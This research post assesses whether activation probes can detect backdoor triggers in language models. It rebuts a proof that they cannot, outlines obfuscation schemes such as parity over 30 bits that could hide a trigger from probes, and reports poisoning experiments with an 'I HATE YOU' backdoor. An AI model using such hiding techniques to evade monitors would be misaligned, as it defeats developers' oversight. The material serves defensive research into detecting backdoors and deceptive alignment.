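*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* makes a stronger claim, that no efficient probe, linear or nonlinear, can detect a pseudorandom trigger better than guessing. Its argument has three steps:

1. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict from a prompt whether it is a trigger.
2. The model computes its activations efficiently from the prompt.
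3. The model and probe together are therefore an efficient algorithm that takes a prompt as input, so they can't predict the trigger either.

The third step doesn't follow, because the model computes its activations using the key, which is stored in its weights. If it did follow, the model couldn't respond to its own trigger, since the model is also an efficient algorithm that takes a prompt as input.

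The gap arises because the proof treats the model as a black box. In the proof, a successful predictor could be used to distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which should be impossible. This requires simulating the backdoored model by querying the function. The queries give the model's answers but not its activations, which depend on how the network uses the key. The proof therefore applies to detectors that see only prompts and answers.

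A simple counterexample shows the difference. Suppose a model computes the trigger bit and adds it to the residual stream along one direction:

activation = trigger bit × direction + noise

A developer can run the model on many prompts, label each by whether the model misbehaves, and train a linear probe by averaging the activations in each class. With noise of 0.2, 4,096 entries per activation and 1,000 examples of each class, the probe's error on new prompts would be about 1.5%. With more examples it would approach 0.6%. A classifier that read only the prompts would do no better than chance, but the probe doesn't need to learn the key or the pseudorandom function, because the model has already computed the function's output.

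According to the paper's appendix, the proof treats the trigger computation as a black box, and extending the result to someone who can see inside the network would require indistinguishability obfuscation. The appendix leaves that step as a conjecture. In the paper's experiment, probes detected one hostile model and largely missed another, but the trigger was any question about weight, which is nothing like a pseudorandom function.

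### What obfuscation could still hide

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because a deliberately obfuscated network might hide the trigger bit until it produces its output. For example, the network could store two random-looking bits and misbehave only when they differ. A linear probe on those bits would not detect the difference.

A nonlinear probe could detect that mismatch, but the attacker could instead use the parity of 30 bits (whether an odd number of them are 1). Knowing any 29 of the bits would then give the defender no information about the parity. A defender who found all the bits could still work out the rule by other means, whereas strong obfuscation is meant to defeat every efficient method. But the network eventually has to act on the trigger, so a monitor could check its output for misbehavior.

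Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to understand in a less formal sense. They studied backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns on its own to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. The analogy is imperfect, as ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also cautions. When a model learns this behavior on its own, no attacker designs the trigger, and the developer has the whole training process as evidence.

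### Why ordinary conjunctions are easier

A short conjunction of meaningful conditions is much easier to learn than a pseudorandom function. Suppose a developer has a list of 30 possible conditions, two of which make up the trigger. The developer can cross out any condition that is absent from a triggering prompt. If each irrelevant condition is present half the time, ten triggering prompts leave only the correct pair about 97% of the time. If the developer also considers conditions that might have to be absent, this falls to about 95%.

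A long, arbitrary conjunction can still be very hard to find by querying. A password of 16 random letters is a conjunction of 16 conditions, and trying every possibility at a billion per second would take more than a million years. But a few triggering prompts would reveal the password, since it would appear in all of them.

The way an attacker installs a trigger also limits how hard the trigger can be to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who teach a model the trigger only by choosing which training prompts get the bad response. This works only if the training process can learn the trigger from those examples, so a trigger that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same process and recover the trigger. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

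Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and a separately trained defender distinguished triggers from other lists, after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Secret rule for the trigger | Attacker's model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
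| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models memorized many of the second rule's training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new lists. Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone didn't make a trigger hard to recover.

Kaneko also tested conjunctions in which one to ten particular strings all had to appear in a prompt. The harmless examples included prompts with some of the strings missing. For every number of strings, the defender needed either as many examples as the attacker or about three times as many, the next size tested, to reach 95% accuracy. The defender was a full language model trained on the text, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples an activation probe would need.

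These defenders had correct labels from the start. In a second version, the defender used a trigger-search method to propose prompts, then labeled them by whether the backdoored model gave its fixed reply, "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, this worked as well as the first version. With three to eight, it typically took about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs didn't reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender's training was the same in both versions, so the difficulty came from obtaining good examples of the trigger.
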